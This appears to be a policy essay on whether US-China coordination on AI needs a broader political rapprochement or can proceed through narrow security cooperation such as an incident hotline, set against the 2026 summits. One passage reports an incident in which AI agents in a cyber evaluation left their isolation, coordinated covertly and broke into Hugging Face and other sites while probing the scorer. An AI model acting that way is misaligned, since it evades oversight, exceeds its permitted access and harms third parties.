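# Whether US-China coordination on AI needs a broader political rapprochement or can proceed as narrow security cooperation

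## The question and the state of US-China talks on AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival in the field. Washington tries to keep its lead partly through export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Both governments also say AI could harm both countries. In 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times and agreed to set up official talks on AI.

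People disagree about what those talks need to succeed. Some think the two governments can make limited security agreements on AI while competing in everything else. Others think agreements strong enough to matter will not be reached, or will not last, unless economic, scientific and political relations also improve.

Rapprochement is a lasting improvement in the overall political relationship between two rival states. Détente is a lesser change, in which tension eases but the states remain rivals. Journalists do not always distinguish the two. When the presidents met in November, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, described a "fragile rapprochement". By the definitions used here, it was détente, because the truce in the trade war runs only to 10 January 2027 and the dispute over chips had just flared up again.

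The claim that AI coordination needs rapprochement could mean three things, and a person can accept one and reject the others. The mildest version is that officials will not discuss AI at all while relations are bad. The second is that the two sides may be able to talk in bad times but cannot agree to anything demanding, such as limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) with verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying. The third is that an agreement made without rapprochement would not survive a crisis over Taiwan, another round of chip restrictions or a new president. A hotline agreed during a friendly month is good evidence about whether talks can start, but weak evidence about whether the two sides can agree to stricter measures, because a hotline demands little of them. It is almost no evidence about whether either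 side would answer the hotline once relations worsened.

### Four terms

Narrow security cooperation means agreements or exchanges that deal only with specific shared dangers and that the parties keep separate from disputes over trade, technology and other issues. An example is a hotline for AI accidents, which is also a confidence-building measure, a step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what either can build.

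Broad engagement means sustained economic, scientific, cultural and political ties that governments pursue either as a condition for AI agreements or to support them. Reviving joint university research would count if it were meant to help scientists on both sides get to know one another before their governments ask them to check each other's claims.

A government practises issue linkage when it ties progress on one issue to concessions or behaviour on another. Beijing would be doing this if it refused to discuss AI accidents until Washington sold it better chips. Compartmentalisation, the opposite, means keeping one area of cooperation going regardless of disputes elsewhere. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to it in September 2026, when he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan that did not cover chip controls, according to *The US has proposed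 an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Narrow cooperation and compartmentalisation often go together, but they are different. A government could offer chips in return for a very narrow agreement, which would be linkage. It could also keep its AI talks separate from other disputes during a period of warm relations, when those disputes posed no threat to the talks.

### Why both governments see shared dangers

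American officials have talked most about misuse by non-state actors. In May 2026 Bessent said the coming talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Both governments have an interest in stopping this spread, because a terrorist group with an AI system that helps it build a biological weapon could strike either country.

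Cyberattack is harder to treat as a common danger, because each state also suspects the other of it. Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But both states face the risk that one will blame the other for an incident caused by a third party or by no one in particular. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned before the Beijing summit that the victim of a malfunctioning AI system could mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack. Such a mistake could turn an AI accident into a military escalation. The underlying danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways their developers or governments cannot stop or correct.

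Two events in 2026 made these dangers less abstract. In April the American developer Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in May that an early version had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and added that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. On 13 May, as Trump's visit to Beijing began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that used Mythos as its example of how fast general-purpose AI is advancing. The essay warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other security problems, and argued that only China and the United States can bring other countries into an effective system of governance.

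The other event happened in July, during a cyber evaluation OpenAI was running with AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had traded messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

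None of these targets was Chinese. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November that if one were, it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The two events worried experts, but it is harder to establish how much they influenced officials. When Bessent publicly described the agenda in May, he spoke of non-state actors. By late September he had added protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The July intrusion came between the two statements and would explain the addition, though Bessent may have had other reasons. A contributor to DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw a real incentive for Beijing to support shared practices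 on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. The contributor expected China to speed up its deployment of agents meanwhile, because Beijing sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

### Geneva, the nuclear statement and a two-year gap

The US and Chinese governments held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation. A diplomat who handled relations with the United States, the Foreign Ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries. This difference may not mean much, but it fits the recurring disagreement over whether AI risk is a technical problem that governments can handle separately from their general relations or a part of those relations.

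The Geneva meeting took place while American chip controls were in force and Chinese officials were objecting to them. So the strict claim that talks cannot start without a rapprochement is false.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva talks with producing this understanding. The one-sentence statement did not cover AI in the warning and communication systems that inform the decision, and it had no means of verification. Neither government had to give up anything it was known to want. Still, both sides continued to treat it as settled, and scholars such as Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, now propose to build on it.

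No second round followed. For two years after Geneva the governments did not formally discuss AI risks at all.

### What the governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. It does not mention AI, although Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

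He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi was in the United States on a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published terms, in nearly the same wording. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence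 (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry did not confirm this. Its spokesperson said that China attached importance to the US position and respected its choice of term, but continued to use "AI", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump wrote on social media that Xi had seemed to like the new name, and that China neither confirmed nor denied this.

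The difference in names matters less than it may seem, because Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. He wants it to replace the older term because "artificial" suggests to him that the intelligence is fake. Researchers usually reserve the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human, and a dialogue on those alone would leave out most of the dangers described above. Each government can keep its own label for an exchange of views, but an agreement that set limits would need one definition that both accepted. The September texts do not contain one under either name.

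The governments differed more in their public remarks than in the texts. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump told reporters the day after Xi's visit ended that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, as the country in the lead, had no reason to open its work to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An American president who talks this way can still support a hotline, but it is difficult to see him accepting inspections of American laboratories, which are the kind of measure the claim about strength concerns.

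The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent had said that both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, as summarised in HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, but the presidents still met and discussed AI.

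The US and Chinese accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in a passage that Global Times took from Xinhua, says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The passage contains no military commitment. Human control of AI in general could include human control of weapons, so the accounts do not contradict each other, but there is no known Chinese confirmation of the specific promise that Bessent described.

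Bessent described the promise loosely, referring in one sentence first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover even a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers far more than the sentence of November 2024, but so far it rests on a television interview with the Treasury secretary.

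Trump's own position on AI rules is also unclear. Euronews titled its 19 November report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On the same day, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two reports are compatible if Trump meant national regulations.

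Every step in the resumption of talks in 2026 came at or just before a summit, which suggests that warmer relations made the talks possible. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump has room to approve the discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead of China in AI. If Chan is right, a narrowing of the American lead could end the talks even if the two presidents remained on good terms. Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

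### What the incident channel leaves open

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but its published terms amount to one sentence. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that an "incident" could be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

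Each of these calls for a different conversation, so the choice among them matters. If agents escape from an American laboratory and enter a Chinese power company's network, Washington has a reason to call, because it wants Beijing to know that nobody ordered an attack. If a thief steals a Chinese model, Beijing has to admit an embarrassing failure in order to warn a rival. If American officials believe that Chinese hackers used AI against an American company, the call is an accusation, and the two governments end up using the channel to continue an old argument.

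Timing is another difficulty. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its later technical report. Had the victim been a Chinese ministry, an American official on a hotline could not have offered truthful reassurance for a week, because neither the US government nor OpenAI would have known the likely source. A useful hotline would therefore also need rules requiring developers to report quickly to their own government.

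The governments also have not said who would answer the line. Bessent's Treasury has led for the United States, opposite Vice Premier He Lifeng, and China's commerce and foreign ministries have both spoken for China about the talks. These are economic officials and diplomats, but in an emergency cyber defence agencies, the armed forces and private companies would have the facts. The two militaries agreed separately in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it is unclear which line the governments would use if a military AI system went wrong.

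### Since Shenzhen

Both governments had promised another exchange in November, which the Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, they kept the promise. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue since then, though officials may have met without announcing it. There is also no published definition of an incident. The presidents did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what both call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

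The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In September the two presidents said they intended to attend each other's summits. In early December Trump told reporters only that he expected China to be represented (Sputnik Türkiye, *Trump*, 2026).

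## The case for narrow security cooperation

The idea that rivals can cooperate on security while remaining rivals comes from a theory of arms control that American strategists developed around 1960. Until then, as the political scientist Robert Jervis recalled in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), most people concerned with disarmament believed either that the superpowers could disarm only after their general conflict had eased or, more commonly, that disarming would itself improve relations.

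The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin accepted neither belief. Michael Krepon, in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), writes that the most widely used definition of arms control comes from their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). It starts from the observation that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Enemies also share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of their competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Jervis pointed out that this was a bold claim. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something, but Schelling and Halperin found major reasons to cooperate in military policy itself, where most people had assumed the conflict was sharpest.

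Suppose, for example, that two states would each gain a great deal by striking first. Even if both want peace, each knows that the other may strike out of fear, so in a crisis waiting seems reckless. Both are safer if neither can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, because a government whose forces would survive an attack can afford to wait. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) that states should want retaliatory forces to be more secure and less prone to accidents, and that working with an enemy to achieve this was compatible with a national military policy.

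Narrow security cooperation does not require either side to trust or like the other. The problem it addresses arises only between rivals. As Jervis noted, arms controllers did not worry that British forces were vulnerable to an American attack. Arms control theory does not require a treaty either. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Schelling and Halperin counted unilateral steps and tacit understandings as arms control. Most current AI proposals are arms control only in this loose sense.

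Jervis wrote, however, that arms control is pointless or even dangerous if either side believes it can deter war only with forces superior to its rival's. Some Americans who favour narrow cooperation on AI similarly think their country's safety depends on staying ahead. Jervis also criticised arms controllers for neglecting the political relations that lead to wars, and James Cameron of King's College London has since urged leaders to make arms control part of a wider strategy of political accommodation.

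### The argument applied to AI

For AI, the argument begins with a danger to both countries, whichever one it comes from. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Singer also thought Beijing had come to see this. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

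Other evidence on the Chinese side is mixed, and researchers seem to have moved faster than companies. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any model they released over the past year.

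If the danger is shared, each government has its own reasons to reduce it, whatever the other does. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that this was true of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each president thought keeping humans in control of the weapons was a good idea regardless of what the other promised, and the governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

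Cooperation based on overlapping interests can extend only as far as those interests overlap. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a short list of risks for it to cover: models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and they could produce faulty code or advice that causes catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expected Trump's transactional style to help, because a president who looks for shared interests and cares less about a liberal international order has fewer quarrels with Beijing over values. But they admitted that AI does not divide neatly into subjects for competition and subjects for cooperation.

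The last step in the argument is that other disputes need not interrupt the cooperation. A quarrel over tariffs does not change either country's interest in preventing an engineered epidemic, so it gives neither a reason to stop talking about one. This is the weakest step, because governments sometimes suspend talks that serve their own interests to show anger about something else.

### Exchanging knowledge without bargaining

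MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ask for very little. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they keep models within safe environments. The two sides would not negotiate reciprocal actions. Senior officials would also attend to give the talks authority, but MacCarthy and Schonander insist on technical expertise because the two delegations in Geneva were badly matched.

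The talks they propose would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any attempt to make China stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. They say red lines and limits on releasing models might come eventually, but only after confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust". So even these advocates of narrow talks do not think self-interest is enough for every agreement.

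In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces the risks because its own security requires it, and the most important decisions happen inside each country. Sheehan argues that talks can make each side better at safety work and show it what the other is doing. Without any information about the other side's safety work, leaders will assume that their rival has given up on safety to win, and will feel pressure to do the same.

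Sheehan thinks trust between the two powers is unrealistic and unnecessary. He wants the talks to build each side's confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks, rather than trust in the other's intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans cannot simply believe them. But a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has really thought about the problem. An official whose agency has run the tests can explain what went wrong with them. The Americans can learn something from this about what China may do, especially when they combine it with an analysis of China's interests.

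The distinction is useful but limited. A government can understand a danger well and still accept the risk, and Sheehan does not claim that understanding guarantees action. The method also depends on who attends, because a delegation of diplomats would reveal little about what Chinese engineers know.

Sheehan expects both countries to learn from each other. Americans have worked on frontier AI safety for longer. China has spent four years building detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and Sheehan thinks Americans could borrow parts of that system without copying the censorship.

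Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, would start cooperation with how to test for the most extreme risks. He compares the tests to crash tests for cars, but they are harder to design because developers update a model after its release and users discover new things it can do. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the fault.

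Some people fear China will use exchanges like these for theft. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Semafor in May 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. In April, the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told a hearing that China would buy what it could and steal what it could not, Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post.

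China's trustworthiness matters little in a pure exchange of knowledge, because China would make no promises it could break. Theft is a more serious concern. The methods American officials and analysts complain about most are chip smuggling and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model to copy its abilities. Neither requires an official dialogue, so cancelling the dialogue would not stop them.

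Talks add the risk that a delegate says too much. Singer would bar each side from explaining how it tries to make models output sensitive data, or sharing the specialist biological knowledge that goes into them. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capability. He would consider one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable worth giving even to an adversary. In practice nobody can measure the two effects so exactly beforehand, and Sheehan concedes that testing for a dangerous ability can come close to learning how to build it. If technical exchange looked too risky, he would have officials discuss broader approaches to testing, which would be safer, but each side would learn less.

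Blumenthal's doubts are not a party position. Semafor also spoke to Andy Kim, a fellow Democrat, who was open to talks but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, who supported them.

### A floor under the competition

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, makes a case for narrow cooperation aimed at people who want to beat China. He visited Beijing as a sceptic and came back with the idea of a "competition floor", which he set out in the Townhall article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Above the floor, the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint over models, chips and markets. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on the weaponisation of AI and on AI that escapes control.

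Beall argued that a mutual threat can sustain such an arrangement without trust, and that the arrangement should last however the rest of the relationship changes. As first steps, he wanted one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging the shared risk, and one official on each side with the authority to build the coordination. In a November speech in New York, Bessent similarly paired plans for cooperation with a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

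Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, makes tighter export controls the main part of his plan. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit, he supported a dialogue confined to safety but thought no effective agreement was attainable yet. By his estimate, China was about eight months behind the United States and believed it could catch up, so it would refuse any limit that made catching up harder. If China did sign an agreement, he thought it would be unlikely to comply and nobody could verify whether it had.

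He therefore wants to change Beijing's calculation. He estimated that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and that much stricter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then see American AI as a grave threat and would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on American AI. It would comply because it feared that superior American models would expose any cheating.

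MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the current dialogue as a negotiation over such limits. His article is more cautious than they suggest. He argues that Trump should aim in Beijing to create the conditions for a later agreement, which would include the mutual limits.

McGuire thus agrees with advocates of rapprochement that strong agreements are out of reach under present conditions, but he would change those conditions by widening the gap in power rather than by improving the relationship, as they would.

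McGuire's plan may take too long. He writes that AI models double in capability every four months, so if the gap took a year to open, they would double three times in the meantime. Brundage and Werner doubt that a lead can last. They think export controls have slowed China but will only delay it from getting very powerful AI, and that the chip shortage has pushed Chinese researchers to use chips more efficiently.

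A larger lead might also have the opposite of the effect McGuire wants. Brundage and Werner warn that Chinese leaders might cut corners on safety or move against Taiwan if they came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. The industry analyst Paul Triolo argues that publicly portraying Chinese progress as theft will make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. November's tighter chip rules did not end the talks, but it is too early to know whether pressure has made Beijing more willing to accept limits.

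### Talking about a slowdown

The most ambitious proposal comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz call on the two governments to discuss how they might slow the development of frontier AI. The term "pacing" comes from an open letter by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who did not specify how it would work.

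Advocates say these talks don't require mutual trust, only that both governments understand how severe the danger is. They argue that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and that an AI system that caused chaos across the country would threaten its rule. They think the Party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. Beijing would then have a selfish reason to ask how Washington plans to prevent this.

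They proposed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI and on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend;
- a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control.

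The presidents' September agreement included only the least demanding of these, the channel, and replaced the working group on pacing with another round of general talks. It did not define a threat or include a promise to publish research.

This is what one would expect if both countries were acting out of self-interest. A country benefits from testing its own models more carefully even if its rival does not do the same, but it falls behind if it slows down alone, so each would want to see the other slowing too. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Self-interest may be enough to start a discussion about pacing, but pacing would require some way to check compliance.

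Conner and his co-authors wanted the two governments to have real options ready if humans began to lose control of AI, though they did not expect the September meeting to produce an agreement. Their proposal on research is easier to defend. The United States might gain from publishing its alignment work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers who used it would be less likely to lose control of their models.

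### Why keep other disputes out

Despite their differences, these authors all want to keep disputes over chips and trade from taking over the safety talks. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." A government that expects concessions in return for making AI safer has a reason to hold back until it gets them, and the government making the concessions has a reason to fear that the work will stop when they do.

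Sheehan adds that safety work done reluctantly is done poorly. A state that gives up missiles reluctantly has still given them up, and inspectors can count them. But finding the dangers in a new AI model takes persistence and some ingenuity, and people who do not care about the answer may run the tests without learning much. Sheehan says the Americans should refuse if Chinese officials offer to work on safety only in exchange for chips.

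A broad settlement would also take too long. It would have to deal with disputes that the two countries have failed to resolve for years, while AI companies release new models every few months. The Center for American Progress paper says that time is scarcer than chips, energy or money in the effort to control AI. Singer goes further, calling a grand bargain that led to a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable".

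Domestic politics also favors narrow cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander note that members of Congress who want tougher chip controls can still support cooperation on safety, as McGuire does. Many of them would presumably oppose a deal that also relaxed those controls.

But the subjects are hard to separate. Bessent's original aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Almost all Chinese models are open, and someone who downloads one can change it without the developer's knowledge, so safeguards are hard to maintain. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss how to make open models safer, a problem nobody has solved. They would not press China to withhold such models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Their rule protects the talks but leaves out the most direct way to stop dangerous models from spreading.

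The two countries can also use safety claims against each other. Xiao Qian described several cases in a September article for Tsinghua CISS, her research centre. American officials had considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had then banned its staff from using Claude. She warned that such actions, if they continued, could undermine the dialogue that both governments had agreed to restart.

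The governments have not insulated their AI talks from trade either, since the economic officials who handle trade also lead on AI. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety. Moving the talks elsewhere would not be simple. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government yet has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy.

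### Whether narrow agreements are too weak to matter

Narrow cooperation may achieve too little even if it works as its advocates hope. Sheehan says his own approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. He treats binding agreements as a bonus.

How serious this weakness is depends on where the danger comes from. If a laboratory's staff did not know how to test for a particular fault, another country's experts could help prevent an accident by explaining the test. The explanation would help much less if the accident would happen because managers were in a hurry. Beall's floor has the same difficulty, since unrestrained competition above it could leave companies less time for safety below it. Talks with China would not remove all of the pressure, either. Thorbecke observes that the fiercest pressure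 on American AI companies seems to come from one another.

Military AI is a test of how far narrow agreements can go. McGuire called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he could think of no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The wider promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen would prove McGuire too pessimistic if both governments confirm and keep it, but keeping it would be hard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, said that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

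Some sceptics think neither narrow cooperation nor better relations would produce a sound agreement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts talks but advises the United States not to sign anything. It argues that AI has no equivalent to the warship tonnage that naval treaties could limit. If that is right, rapprochement would not solve the problem, because inspectors would still have nothing comparable to measure.

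Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States and China could make their commitments verifiable by tracking the use of computing power, which developers need in large amounts to build frontier models. They also warned in the spring of 2025 that negotiations would be difficult while the two countries were fighting a trade war.

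## The case that AI safety needs a better overall relationship

Robert Wright, an American journalist who writes about evolution, religion and foreign policy, has argued since 2023 that the United States must repair its relationship with China if the two countries are to manage AI safely. In a June 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he agreed that countries on tense terms can still make some deals. But he thinks a few separate, "somewhat effective" deals will probably not be enough as time passes.

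### Wright's argument

Wright made the case in The Washington Post article *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II* (Wright, 2023). He wrote that AI was almost certain to put many people out of work, give hackers better tools and help partisans stir up conflict, and that these harms were enough to support his argument even for readers who doubted that AI might wipe out humanity.

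In 2026 he stressed dangers that cross borders, such as bioweapons and self-copying hacking programs. American law alone cannot keep Americans safe from these, so the United States needs to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI, and other countries need to know the same about the United States.

According to the 2023 essay, governments would have to monitor AI closely and intrusively, and revise the rules from time to time. Wright told the law professor Jack Goldsmith in an interview titled *The God Test*, after Wright's 2026 book, that a pause in training major new models would be the easiest to monitor, because a huge cluster of chips is not hard to spot. But rules about what people do with open models would need much more detailed checks. Inspectors who look that closely can also learn trade secrets, so a government that fears the inspectors' country has good reason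 to keep them out.

A list of forbidden AI capabilities would also soon be out of date, and the two governments would have to negotiate again. If they were hostile, each round would give them another chance to suspect a trick or walk away. Treaties that limit the number of missiles have less of this problem and can stand for years, because what counts as a missile hardly changes.

Wright concluded that American foreign policy should be organised around AI rather than a second cold war. In the newsletter version, *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (Wright, 2023), he compared the change he wanted to the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article on containing the Soviet Union. This time, however, the United States would turn towards engagement. He wanted a world more like that of the early 2000s, before relations with China worsened.

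He also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, who believed that bitter competition between the two countries would make responsible governance impossible. But Hinton's precedent for cooperation was nuclear arms control, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during the Cold War. That precedent supports the case for narrow cooperation at least as much as it supports Wright's.

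Despite the word "first" in his title, Wright thinks governments should talk before they are on friendly terms, and he welcomed Trump's decision to discuss AI with Beijing. His argument that better relations should come first applies to agreements that need inspection and regular revision.

Even for those, he doubts that formal inspection would be enough. He also wants "organic transparency", the knowledge that countries pick up about each other when their scientists have drinks after a conference and their businesspeople meet. During the Cold War, he says, Americans felt sure that France and Britain were not plotting against them, partly because they had so much contact with both countries. Goldsmith objected that the United States was protecting those countries militarily, which made cooperation much easier. If Goldsmith is right, the contact was partly a result of the alliance, and the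 same contact with China might reassure Americans much less.

In *The God We Deserve*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz asked Wright what he would do as president. Wright's answer amounted to broad engagement in pursuit of rapprochement. He would stop trying to change how other countries govern themselves, expand economic, cultural and scientific ties with China, and avoid threatening it when there was nothing to gain. China could remain a competitor, but he wanted the two countries to stop thinking of each other as adversaries.

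Labenz pointed out that the two countries would still need new rules and that it is hard to look inside somebody else's data centre. Wright did not describe those rules. In *Book review*, a sympathetic blog post about *The God Test*, Bayesian Investor also wished Wright had gone into more detail about AI policy.

### Cognitive empathy and a global community

Wright spends more time on psychology than on policy because he thinks politicians will find it easy to stir up fear of China as long as the public is ready to believe the worst. His remedy is "cognitive empathy", which means working out how a situation looks to someone else. Kaiser Kuo, in *But China!*, distinguishes it from emotional empathy, which means feeling what the other person feels. Cognitive empathy does not require agreement either. For example, American officials describe chip controls as a defence against what China might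 do with powerful AI, while many Chinese people think the United States simply wants to keep China down. An American who considers that view unfair still needs to know about it to predict how Beijing will respond to the next restriction.

Wright blames much of the difficulty on attribution error. People tend to blame circumstances for a friend's bad behaviour but treat an enemy's as proof of bad character. When the enemy behaves well, they assume it is a pose. This makes it hard for a country to stop being seen as an enemy. If China offered to limit its AI, Americans who thought this way would suspect a trick, and Chinese officials might see an American offer as a plan to lock in a lead.

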